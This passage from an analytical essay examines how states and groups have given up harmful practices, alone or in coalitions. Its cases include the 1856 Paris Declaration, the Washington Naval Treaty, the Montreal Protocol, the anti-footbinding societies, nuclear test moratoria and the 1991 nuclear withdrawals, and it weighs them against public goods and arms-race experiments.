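A privateer was a private ship that a government licensed to capture enemy merchant ships in wartime. At the end of the Crimean War, seven European powers agreed to give up privateering in the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* of 16 April 1856, usually called the Paris Declaration. It also protected enemy goods on neutral ships and neutral goods on enemy ships, except for war supplies, and made blockades binding only if they were effective. According to lagen.nu's *Paris Declaration, 1856*, the text grew out of an arrangement that two of the powers, Britain and France, had made in 1854 for the war.

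The signatories promised to invite all other states to join, and virtually all of them joined; lagen.nu lists 65 parties. Lemnitzer's *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* describes the Declaration as the first modern treaty open to every state and meant to create universal rules.

The Declaration of Paris probably spread so far because most of its benefits went only to members. It bound its parties only towards each other. A state that stayed out could keep its privateers, but it couldn't rely on the Declaration to protect its ships from enemy privateers, or its trade when it was neutral. A cleaner atmosphere, by contrast, benefits even states that did nothing to clean it. *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation* adds that states had to accept all four rules or none, and promise not to make any later agreement on maritime law that omitted one of them. A small trading nation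 that wanted its rights as a neutral therefore had to renounce privateering too.

The United States refused because it had a small navy and expected to need privateers in a war with a European power. It offered to join if the others would also exempt private property at sea from capture, apart from war supplies, but not all of them agreed. Lemnitzer (2014), in *Power, Law and the End of Privateering*, calls the Declaration "an aggressive and successful British move" against what was then the main American weapon in any war with Britain. Hattendorf (2015), reviewing the book, notes that some saw the ban as progress and others as a way to stop smaller nations from doing major damage.

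The United States nevertheless followed the rules without joining. In 1861, at the start of its Civil War, it announced that it would respect them during the fighting, and it made a similar promise in 1898 during its war with Spain. These promises resemble the pledges that the combined view predicts, but the United States gave up little by making them. In 1861 the Southern rebels wanted to use privateers, so the government in Washington had a strong reason to support a ban. It even offered to join the Declaration that year. *Mr. Dayton to Mr. Seward*, a dispatch from the American minister in Paris, reported that Britain and France would agree only if its joining had no bearing on the American conflict. By 1898 the United States had a stronger navy than Spain and didn't need privateers.

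The ban on privateering lasted, though steam-powered navies were probably making privateers less useful anyway. The rules on trade were less durable. A British judge called the Declaration a recognised part of the law of nations in September 1914, but according to The Spectator (1919), it "very soon had to be superseded" in practice.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships. At a conference in Washington in 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three countries stop building capital ships, the largest warships, for ten years. They would also scrap enough battleships to bring the tonnage of their fleets into a ratio of 5:5:3.

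Zagare treats this as an example of a coalition that grows through bargaining. Britain and the United States quickly united around the proposal. Japan held out for 70 per cent of each country's tonnage instead of the proposed 60. It accepted 60 after the other two let it keep the new battleship *Mutsu* and scrap the *Settsu*, an older, smaller one, instead. They also promised not to fortify their bases in parts of the Pacific. The 1922 treaty also covered France and Italy, which were each allowed 1.75 tons for every 5 allowed to Britain and to the United States.

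It worked for a time. The five powers could not extend it to the numbers of smaller warships until Britain and the United States settled their differences. When the two met Japan in Geneva in 1927, they couldn't agree on what counted as equality in cruisers, and Japan stood by and benefited. They agreed on a formula in 1929, and Japan accepted limits on these ships in London the following year. But Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the treaties expired two years later.

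No wave of pledges followed from other naval powers. The strong had limited their fleets without giving them up, so a country with a small navy still had almost as much to fear as before. The concessions of 1922 persuaded Japan to join the treaty, but they were not enough to keep it in once its ambitions had grown, because a government that wanted to dominate East Asia could gain more by building freely than by accepting three-fifths of the strength of either rival.

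### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of these contracts dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required a complete phase-out.

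Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed at the outset. The treaty would take effect only when at least eleven parties had ratified it and those parties accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. The consumption threshold prevented small users from bringing the treaty into force without the large ones. The treaty took effect in January 1989 and now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

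The trade ban that Barrett describes was one cause of this growth, but money and technology also mattered. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund to help pay for their switch to substitutes. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies were also developing new substitutes, which made it cheaper for everyone to stop using CFCs. The removal of a threat can't explain the growth, because no country used CFCs to protect itself against another's CFCs.

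The case is good evidence that a core group can grow until it includes everyone, but much weaker evidence that outsiders will stop without bargaining, since they joined a treaty that offered them payments and threatened them with penalties. The treaty has also had problems with cheating and substitutes. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Some of the replacement gases turned out to warm the climate strongly, so in 2016 the parties agreed to reduce those too.

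### The societies against footbinding

A core group can also consist of private families. For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet to keep them small, which was extremely painful and crippled many women. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) explains that even families that disliked the practice continued it because they believed a daughter with natural feet could not make a proper marriage. No family could change this by itself, and bans by China's Manchu rulers had failed.

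In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their converts, whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons meant the daughters had possible husbands, so families that joined were no longer acting alone. Western women started a national society in 1895. Chinese reformers founded their own in 1897, and it eventually had 300,000 members.

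Mackie uses one of Schelling's diagrams to explain how such a society could change everyone's behaviour. The figures below are invented, but they follow the same reasoning and show the value of each choice to one family, depending on how many of 100 other families choose natural feet.

| Other families choosing natural feet | Binding | Natural feet | Binding, after a campaign | Natural feet, after a campaign |
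|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 | −4 | −16 |
| 30 | 3 | −5 | −1 | −1 |
| 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 6 | 34 |

Before the campaign, a society of about 40 families does as well as if everyone had continued binding, and a slightly larger one does better. But each member could still get 4 instead of 0 by going back to binding while the others did not, so the society depends on its members keeping their promises. Mackie notes that breaking a public pledge damaged a family's honour.

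The society then persuades people that bound feet are worth 4 less than they had thought and natural feet 4 more. A family now does better by changing once 30 others have changed, instead of 50. The society has already passed 30, so all the remaining families change too, without anyone having to pay or punish them. After that nobody is tempted to go back, because binding brings 6 and natural feet bring 34.

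Footbinding did end quickly. Mackie cites figures for Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, where it fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. But Bossen and Gates offer a rival explanation for this decline in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). Drawing on interviews with elderly village women, they argue that parents bound their daughters' feet partly to keep them at handwork such as spinning, and that the practice declined when factories made this work less valuable. In their data, girls who earned income from handwork had about twice the odds of having bound feet, though a later analysis of mostly the same data found a smaller difference.

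Rose Hadshar weighs the two explanations in *How moral progress happens* (2022) and tentatively concludes that the campaign brought the change forward by years or even decades in the cities, but probably made little difference to its timing in the countryside. The campaign worked largely through writing and urban meetings, and 87 per cent of the rural women in the later analysis were illiterate. Mackie replies to Gates that the two accounts are complementary. Like the campaign in the table, cheap factory cloth could have made binding less valuable and so reduced the number of families needed to get the rest to stop. The societies are therefore good evidence of how a pledge among some families can make stopping safe, but weaker evidence that such a pledge changed a whole country.

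More recent events in Senegal give the theory some further support. Mackie's paper predicted that similar pledges could help end female genital cutting in Africa. In 1998 Mackie learned that villagers in Malicounda had already devised one without knowing of the theory, and that nearby villages had followed with their own.

### Cartels and rising outsiders

Outsiders may see a contract among the strong as a cartel that protects the leaders' lead. Whether this complaint is fair depends less on the founders' motives than on which practice they give up. In Zagare's game, the outsider gets 4/3 when the other two stop and nothing when everyone continues, even if the pair acts purely out of self-interest. In the chain, the strong give up what frightens the weak. In 1856, however, Britain kept the world's largest navy and gave up privateers, which mattered much more to the United States than to Britain.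 A weak state has good reason to resist a ban that removes its best weapons but not its rivals'.

Suspicion can also stop the chain of pledges, even when the contract is fair. Suppose each weak party suspects that the strong have hidden 10 of their 60 units. Each then believes it faces 45 units instead of 35, and none of them pledges. The strong therefore need verification that convinces outsiders as well as each other. Two rivals that inspect each other in secret might trust their own contract completely and still attract no pledges.

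A rising outsider is a more serious problem, because it may gain most by staying out. A party with 5 units is a minor danger while two others have 30 each, but if everyone else stops, it has the only 5 units left. If it can build up to 30 while the others dismantle theirs, the contract will have made it the strongest party.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 ran into this difficulty. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but China was not a party and built up missiles of its own. When the United States ended the treaty in August 2019, its officials cited Russian violations. Zagare argues that the main concern was China, because the treaty prevented the United States from putting such missiles in Asia. Both parties had kept many other nuclear weapons, so China still had reasons to fear them. Even so, the treaty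 did not lead China to stop its missile buildup, which helped to end the treaty.

The core group could try to include a rising party from the start, but that party will want terms that reflect its future strength, as Japan did in 1921. The strong could also keep some of their power as insurance, but this might deter the weak from stopping. If each strong party in the example kept 5 units, every weak party would face 45 units instead of 35, and none would stop. Or the strong could give up everything and reserve the right to resume if an outsider grew beyond an agreed size. That would protect them only if they could detect the growth in time and rebuild faster than the outsider could expand.

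## What experiments show about whether others follow

The decision rule requires a value for the chance of following (p), but the historical record never shows what the same rival would have done without the pledge. Experimenters can compare the two cases by letting one player act first in some groups but not in others, then counting how many of the other players do the same. Most experimenters use a public goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma for several players.

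In a common version of the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens, which they can keep or give to a group project. Every token given returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including the giver. For each token given, the giver loses 0.6 and the other three gain a total of 1.2. Each player ends up with 20 tokens if nobody gives any, and 32 if everyone gives all of theirs. Giving tokens represents restraint, and keeping them represents continuing the harmful practice.

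### Following once

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 students play a public goods game once. Each student stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About a third were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what others gave. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, later experiments replicated these findings.

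If a third of rivals are free riders, the chance that a group of three contains none is only about 0.3. This matters when a practice does its full damage as long as one party continues. The shares of free riders and conditional cooperators also don't give p directly, because a conditional cooperator may follow only partly.

Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, measured more directly whether others follow. They paired 192 students at the University of Nottingham for 18 rounds, changing the pairs between rounds. One player in each pair, the leader, chose first. Each player could keep 40 pence or contribute it to a project that paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability. At 30 pence this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a contributor gives up 40 pence and gets back 30, while the other player also gets 30.

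In some sessions, both players knew the return and the follower saw what the leader had done. When the return was 30 pence, followers contributed in a third of the cases in which the leader had contributed, and never when the leader had not. So p was 0.33, and q, the chance that a follower would contribute if the leader did not, was zero. A leader lost 10 pence if the follower did not contribute and gained 20 pence if the follower did, so the threshold for p was also one third and leading just broke even.

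At this return, followers contributed 27 per cent of the time when they could not see the leader's choice and 9 per cent of the time when they could. Most leaders kept their money, and followers who saw this kept theirs. Across all returns, making the leader's choice visible did not significantly change total contributions. A state that everyone is watching may therefore discourage others from restraint if it declines to go first.

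The results were very different when only the leader knew the return. Followers contributed 81 per cent of the time when the leader had contributed and 8 per cent of the time when the leader had not. Leaders responded to this, and at a return of 30 pence they contributed in 75 per cent of cases if the follower could see their choice and in 15 per cent if not. When followers could see the leader's choice, total contributions were about 50 per cent higher, and leaders earned £11.70 on average instead of £10.10.

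These followers could expect to gain by contributing, so they were not making a sacrifice. An informed leader's contribution suggested that the return was 30 or 60 pence, so followers who copied it gave up 40 pence for an expected 45. The result supports Hermalin's account of leadership as a signal, though the earlier experiment on his model found that reciprocity mattered more. Potters and colleagues suggest that signalling worked well in their game because it had a single equilibrium, which was efficient and paid both players equally. The earlier experiment used a more complicated game and repeated pairings, which leave more room for reciprocity.

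A pledge that convinces rivals a weapon is useless may therefore be much more likely to attract followers than one that asks them to give up something they know is valuable. The lower figure is probably the better starting point for the second kind of pledge. In a similar game by Clark and Sefton, which Potters and colleagues cite for comparison, 37 per cent of followers cooperated after the leader cooperated, and 3 per cent did after the leader did not.

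### Continuing to follow

People usually give less as a repeated public goods game goes on. The usual explanation, which *Conditional cooperation* takes from Fischbacher and colleagues, is that conditional cooperators cut back when there are free riders in the group. Suppose three members of a group of four each give 10 tokens in the first round, and in each later round give 90 per cent of the average they saw the other three members give in the previous one. If the fourth member never gives anything, each of the other three gives 6 tokens in the second round, then 3.6, then 2.2.

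Cooperation can also decline without any free riders. If all four members follow the 90 per cent rule, contributions still fall to 3.9 tokens by the tenth round. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline mainly to this imperfect matching, in which many people are willing to cooperate but want to contribute a little less than the others. Well-disposed states could drift back towards a harmful practice in the same way if each allowed itself slightly more of it than it thought the others were doing.

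Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, tested whether a leader can stop the drift by continuing to set a good example. They had 96 students in Erfurt play in 24 groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In half of the groups, one randomly chosen member contributed first in every round. The researchers also paid players for accurately guessing what the others would contribute. In the first round, the leader's contribution strongly influenced both the followers' guesses and their contributions. Later, followers paid more attention to what other followers had done in earlier rounds than to the leader's current contribution. A leader who started with a small contribution could hardly make up for it by giving more afterwards.

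This is a problem for trial pledges and for Osgood's programme, since both begin with small steps. But Osgood's first steps respond to an existing rivalry, whereas these players started with no history. His programme also requires a state to persist, and the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, in which each state gets 2 when both continue and 4 when both stop, shows why. Two states that play tit-for-tat and start by continuing will continue forever. If one stops for a single round and then goes back to copying, they take turns exploiting each other, and each alternates between getting 0 and 6. If it stops for two rounds in a row, the rival copies its first stop in the second round, and both get 4 from then on. Compared with continuing, the state loses 2 in the first round and gains 2 in every later round.

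Psychologists tested such initiatives mostly by having people play against a partner whose moves the experimenter controlled. Lindskold (1978) reviewed this work in *Trust Development, the GRIT Proposal, and the Effects of Conciliatory Acts on Conflict and Cooperation* and found broad support for Osgood's programme. People often exploited a partner that cooperated unconditionally. Tit-for-tat was more successful, and a partner that announced its conciliatory steps, carried them out and still resisted exploitation could do at least as well as tit-for-tat. The evidence therefore favours a series of unconditional steps within a conditional strategy, and counts against unlimited restraint. It is weaker evidence of how two real adversaries would behave, because a programmed partner does not become frightened or lose patience.

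For their meta-analysis *Leading-by-example*, Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023) collected the original data from 14 experiments in which leaders were chosen at random. On average, members gave 51 per cent of their tokens in groups with a leader and 38 per cent in groups without one. In the 11 experiments that included both kinds of group (369 groups in all), the difference was 11 percentage points after allowing for differences between the experiments.

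Contributions fell by about 1.2 points per round without a leader and 0.7 with one. This slower decline is less certain than the higher level of contributions with a leader, since it lost statistical significance when Eisenkopf and Kölpin left out one experiment. Leaders did not reduce their contributions faster than their followers did, so followers who gave less did not cause leaders to give up.

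### Whether the leader ends up better off

In the same data, leaders gave 60 per cent of their tokens and followers 48 per cent. *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer 2023), a separate meta-analysis, similarly finds that followers give about 79 per cent as much as the leader. The averages from Eisenkopf and Kölpin give these results when applied to the four-player game above.

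| | Tokens given | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 12 | 24.3 |
| Follower | 9.6 | 26.7 |
| Member of a group without a leader | 7.6 | 24.6 |

Each follower gains about two tokens from having a leader, while the leader earns about as much as they would have in a group without one. Eichenseer also finds that leaders benefit less than followers but usually do no worse than players in a leaderless group.

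Once a player is the leader, though, giving can still be worthwhile. An extra token costs the leader 0.6, and each extra token a follower gives in response returns 0.4 to the leader. With three followers, the leader gains if each responds with more than half a token. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate a response of about 0.7. By their figures, a leader who gave nothing could expect each follower to give only about 9 per cent of their tokens, which would leave the leader with about 22. The true response may be smaller, because leaders have reason to give more in cooperative groups, which also pairs generous leaders with generous followers.

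So a state that is already watched may gain by setting a good example, but one that nobody expects to lead has little reason to volunteer. Eichenseer reports that only a small proportion of players in laboratory experiments are willing to bear the burden of leading. In *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006) found that only a minority of groups managed to install a leader when they had to do so themselves, although groups with leaders did much better.

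Güth and colleagues also gave some leaders the power to exclude members, which raised contributions more than leading by example alone. Eichenseer likewise finds that leadership works better when experimenters add punishments and rewards. The power to exclude brings leadership closer to a contract, because each member's benefits depend on how that member behaves. States cannot exclude one another from cleaner air or an orbit with less debris.

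Results are mixed on whether leadership works better when the same player always leads. Güth and colleagues found no significant difference between fixed and rotating leaders, but in both meta-analyses, leadership worked less well when it rotated.

### When the other player can strike

A state that stops arming may invite an attack, while a leader in a public goods game risks only a few tokens. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) included the risk of attack in a game that 228 students in Australia played in fixed pairs. In each of 12 rounds, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars and could buy a "rocket" for 1 dollar. A player with more rockets could pay 1.50 dollars to strike the other, who then lost all earlier earnings and 90 per cent of later ones. If the two had equal numbers of rockets, a strike ruined both. In a thirteenth and final round,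 players could strike but not buy rockets.

Most players bought a rocket, and many games ended in a strike, even though striking brought no profit. Two selfish players who each trusted the other to be rational would never have bought a rocket or struck.

| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spent on rockets (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets visible | 29 | 45% | 7.22 |
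| Rockets hidden | 29 | 10% | 7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | 2.43 |
| The same, with opportunities to trade | 26 | 27% | 3.27 |

The experiment provides more evidence about the security lost (L) than about p, which it does not measure because the players could not disarm. In the version with visible rockets, the closest thing to unilateral restraint was not buying a rocket when the other player did. One player got ahead in 17 of the 29 pairs, and in 13 of those the player who was ahead attacked, usually at once. The other 12 pairs bought rockets in every round and remained at peace. Because the players chose when to buy, the pairs in which one player got ahead may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

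Most strikes were probably not due to malice. In a survey after the first two versions, 82 per cent of those who had bought rockets said they wanted insurance or security, and fewer than 5 per cent said they wanted to strike. A player who was ahead might still strike for fear that the other would catch up. A pledge should reassure such a player, but in this game one side's restraint gave a frightened rival more opportunity to strike.

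Hiding the rockets greatly reduced strikes, because nobody could be sure of being ahead, but it did not reduce spending. Verification may therefore carry a risk as well as a benefit. Each side needs to see that the other has stopped, but a rival that can count a state's remaining weapons also knows when it could win.

When one player started ahead, seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets, and in three of those seven the player who started behind never bought a rocket. A player with a secure lead seems to have had less reason to fear the other. This gives some support to the idea that a weak party can safely stop, but only as long as the strong one chooses not to attack.

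Trade made peace more likely despite the players' unequal power. In every round until one of them struck, the two players could divide a further 7 dollars, and they almost always agreed to split it equally. Abbink and colleagues did not test trade between players who started with equal power.

### The size of a tipping minority

In some conflicts, each party mainly wants to do what the others are doing. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied how many people it takes to change a convention of this kind. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and earned money if both gave a picture the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters introduced a minority who always used a different one. Minorities of about a quarter of the group or more got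 most of the others to switch, and smaller ones failed.

A committed quarter of a group can be enough to convert the rest because people go by what those they met recently did. Suppose each ordinary member uses whichever name most of their last five partners used. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name, about 10 per cent of the others will by chance have heard it from most of their last five partners, and will switch. That raises the share using the new name to 33 per cent, which leads more people to switch, taking it to 40 per cent, then 49, and eventually everyone. If the committed minority is only 15 per cent, the share stops rising just below 20 per cent.

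The committed minority kept to the new name however often it failed to match, as parties that had made unconditional pledges would. But the experimenters had arranged for them to do so, and the people they converted had no temptation (A) to go back, because using the old name earned them nothing extra once others had changed. The result therefore applies to assurance games, such as the marriage conventions behind footbinding. It does not show that a quarter of the world's states could end an arms race by pledging to stop.

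### From students to governments

The stakes in these experiments were small. A leader in Nottingham risked losing 10 pence in a round, and the average student took home £11.52. The comparison can still hold, because the decision rule depends on the ratio of losses to gains. But people may accept a fair gamble for pennies that they would refuse if their lives were at stake. In the earlier example of a state that feared for its survival, p had to exceed 0.84, and both rates that Potters and colleagues found, 0.33 and 0.81, are below that.

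Followers in the experiments could also be sure of what the leader had done, because the leader had already given the money and the computer reported it accurately. A government that hears a pledge has to judge whether its rival will keep it for years and whether the rival has hidden anything. This suggests that the laboratory figures are too high for bare promises. They may be less misleading for steps that rivals can see and that are hard to reverse, such as destroying a missile in front of inspectors.

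Other differences could make states more willing than students to follow. Governments have reputations to protect and can talk before they act. They also know much more about each other than anonymous players do, though that knowledge helps a pledge only if it gives them reason to trust each other.

Groups of three to six players are close in size to the small number of powers that matter in many arms races. But contributions in these games add up, so one free rider cannot cancel what the others have given. In an arms race, a single state that keeps a decisive weapon can undo the benefit of the others giving theirs up. The tipping experiments are even less like an arms race, because any member of a group of 20 or 30 could replace any other.

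Most leadership experiments give every player the same resources and the same return. Only one of the 14 that Eisenkopf and Kölpin collected gave players unequal returns. The finding that followers respond to a randomly chosen equal is therefore limited evidence about whether a strong state would follow a weak one, or whether a weak state would believe a strong one that pledged first.

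## When states restrained themselves first

Governments risk far more than players in a laboratory, yet several have given up a harmful practice before their rivals agreed to do the same. Five questions help to compare these cases: what the state gave up, how much security it lost, whether its rivals followed, whether the rivals would have stopped anyway, and whether the state kept its promise. The fourth is the hardest to answer because historians can only estimate the chance that the rivals would have stopped without the pledge, which is q in the decision rule.

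### Britain's smaller battleship programme

In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all earlier ones look obsolete. That July a new Liberal government unconditionally cut the year's building programme from four large armoured ships to three. It also said it would start only two the next year, and add a third if the powers at the coming peace conference at The Hague failed to agree to limit armaments.

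Britain gave up very little security by cutting its naval building programme. It had by far the largest navy and the only dreadnought, and Germany did not start building one until 1907. The Admiralty accepted the cut, and the government wanted to save money anyway.

Germany did not follow. In April 1907 its chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, announced that Germany would not discuss arms limits at The Hague, and the conference only recommended that governments study the question. In 1908 Germany raised its building rate to four large ships a year. Britain had already added the third ship, and in 1909, amid public alarm about the German navy, it approved eight.

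The British cut probably didn't cause the German increase. Germany had been expanding its fleet under a series of navy laws since 1898, and its leaders saw limits as a way to preserve Britain's lead. But the case shows how little a small cut by the strongest party can achieve. In Kydd's model, a gesture is informative only if a hostile state would refuse to make it, and Britain could have skipped one battleship just as easily if it had wanted to dominate Germany.

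### Three attempts to stop nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1958 and 1987 to stop nuclear tests, and each time one of them acted first. The rivals and the practice were much the same each time, so the different results are some evidence of when a rival will follow.

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union became the first to announce a halt to all its nuclear tests, but it kept the right to resume if the United States and Britain did not stop too. It had just finished a large series and the Americans were about to begin one, so a halt then would have set the Americans back much more. They went ahead with 35 explosions in the Pacific.

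President Eisenhower made a counter-offer on 22 August, the day after a conference of Western and Soviet-bloc scientists finished work on how to detect tests. The United States would stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks were due to begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested again that autumn, and all three countries stopped after its last explosion in early November.

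This pause lasted almost three years without a treaty, and the promises behind it grew weaker. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet government had promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first nuclear device in February 1960, and Moscow complained that the French tests benefited France's allies. So when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, it could claim that its condition was no longer met.

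The Soviet Union then carried out more than 50 nuclear tests in about two months, including the largest explosion in history. A series of that size takes months to plan, so the Soviet government must have been preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. The United States responded with underground tests within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. The security lost (L) in this pause therefore came mainly from unequal readiness. A state that stands down its test teams loses more than a rival that keeps them prepared. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

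Fifteen months later Kennedy came close to doing so. In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". People often remember this pledge as unilateral, and it was, but it was also conditional. It was much safer than the earlier moratorium, because other countries could detect atmospheric explosions from outside Soviet territory and the United States could go on testing underground.

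The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, praised the speech, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. On 2 July he proposed a treaty that would exempt underground tests, and by 25 July American, British and Soviet negotiators had agreed on the text. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this sequence the "Kennedy experiment" and treated it as a trial of something like Osgood's programme.

The experiment had no control group, though, and Khrushchev already had reasons to agree. The crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba had frightened both governments the previous October, and both had finished large test series by the end of 1962. Before Kennedy spoke, Khrushchev had also agreed to receive the Western negotiators. The speech may well have helped the negotiators finish quickly, but q was probably high.

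The three countries kept the treaty, which spared people all over the world a great deal of fallout but did not slow the arms race much. The United States carried out about 800 of its roughly 1,030 tests underground, most of them after 1963. Before the Senate approved the treaty, American military chiefs had insisted on a vigorous underground programme and on staying ready to resume atmospheric tests. The government therefore kept L small by paying for underground testing as a substitute.

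Mikhail Gorbachev, a later Soviet leader, tried to stop underground tests as well. His pause began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He promised to keep it until the end of the year whatever the United States did (a trial pledge), and for longer if the Americans stopped too (a conditional pledge). The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the pause, but Gorbachev extended it several times before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

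President Reagan's government replied that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, while the United States still needed to check old weapons and develop new ones. It also doubted that anyone could verify a ban. Gorbachev addressed that doubt in 1986 by letting American scientists, working with a private environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. That August the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests, but it dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in October. The pledge had persuaded many American politicians but not Reagan's government, which decided whether to test.

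Timing explains much of the difference between the three attempts. In the spring of 1958 and in 1985, the first mover stopped just after finishing a series of its own tests, when its rival still had tests it wanted to carry out. In 1963 both sides had recently finished theirs. A state that stops when it is most convenient keeps its L low, but it may raise its rival's cost of following and make its sincerity harder to believe.

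Both countries eventually stopped testing. Gorbachev announced another pause in October 1991, and Congress imposed one on the United States a year later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and the Americans had much less to fear. These pauses still depend on promises. Gungor reports that in August 2026 the UN secretary-general urged nuclear-armed states to maintain them and to bring the test-ban treaty into force.

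### Biological weapons and a secret breach

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. It would limit its research to defence and dispose of its stocks. By 1973 it had destroyed them.

Many American officials thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The direct benefit (d) was therefore probably greater than L, and the United States did not need other countries to follow.

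In 1969 Britain proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons, but the Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time. It dropped this demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. More than 180 states have joined, so almost every country has renounced biological weapons on paper. Nixon's announcement that the United States would give them up probably helped, since it could then argue for a ban without asking others to give up something it meant to keep.

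The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret programme. From the early 1970s, a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat did much of the work, and it came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

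Soviet scientists who later emigrated recalled a widespread belief that the Americans had a hidden programme too. If the people in charge believed this, destroying the American stocks had failed to convince the rival that mattered most. The belief may also have been a convenient excuse. Inspectors might have helped in either case, but the convention provides for none, and the Soviet Union would hardly have accepted them in 1972.

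If Nixon had needed Soviet compliance, the pledge would have been a serious mistake. But the Soviet breach did limited damage to American security, because the United States still had the weapons that deterred an attack. The case also shows that counting signatures can badly overstate how many rivals have given up the practice.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons (about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads). It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers and 450 long-range missiles off alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps, but most of the American cuts did not depend on its answer.

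Gorbachev replied eight days later that the Soviet Union would destroy its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and short-range missile warheads, remove similar weapons from its ships, and take 503 long-range missiles off alert. Yeltsin confirmed and extended these promises in January 1992. According to one common estimate, the two sides together withdrew up to 17,000 weapons from service.

The Americans lost almost no security (L) by making the pledge. Their nuclear artillery in Germany had such a short range that many of its shells would have exploded on German soil, and the Soviet army it was meant to stop was already leaving eastern Europe. The gain from others' restraint (G) was unusually large, because a failed coup in Moscow that August had raised the fear that Soviet warheads might end up with breakaway republics or thieves. With L so small and G so large, even a slim chance that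 the Soviets would follow (p) would have justified the pledge.

Gorbachev shared that fear, so he might have withdrawn many of these weapons anyway. But within days of Bush's announcement, he made promises that matched Bush's almost category by category, which suggests that the announcement affected at least their timing and scope.

A treaty would probably have come too late, because the two countries had spent nine years on their last agreement on long-range weapons, and the Soviet Union dissolved three months after Bush's speech. This is the best historical support for the argument that a pledge can take effect before treaty negotiations begin.

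Both sides moved quickly, but neither promised inspections or an exchange of figures, so the cuts were hard to verify. Western estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range warheads in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000. If Russia destroyed 10,000, outsiders could not tell whether it had about 2,000 left or nearly 12,000. Russia has said that it carried out nearly all of its promises, while American officials have said that it did not finish. Russia probably still has between 1,000 and 2,000 of these weapons, and no treaty limits them.

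### Britain and the slave trade

None of these states gave up something it badly needed. Britain came much closer in 1807, when Parliament banned British subjects from trading in African slaves. Kaufmann and Pape point out in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that British ships had carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, that British colonies dependent on slave labour produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar, and that both shares were rising.

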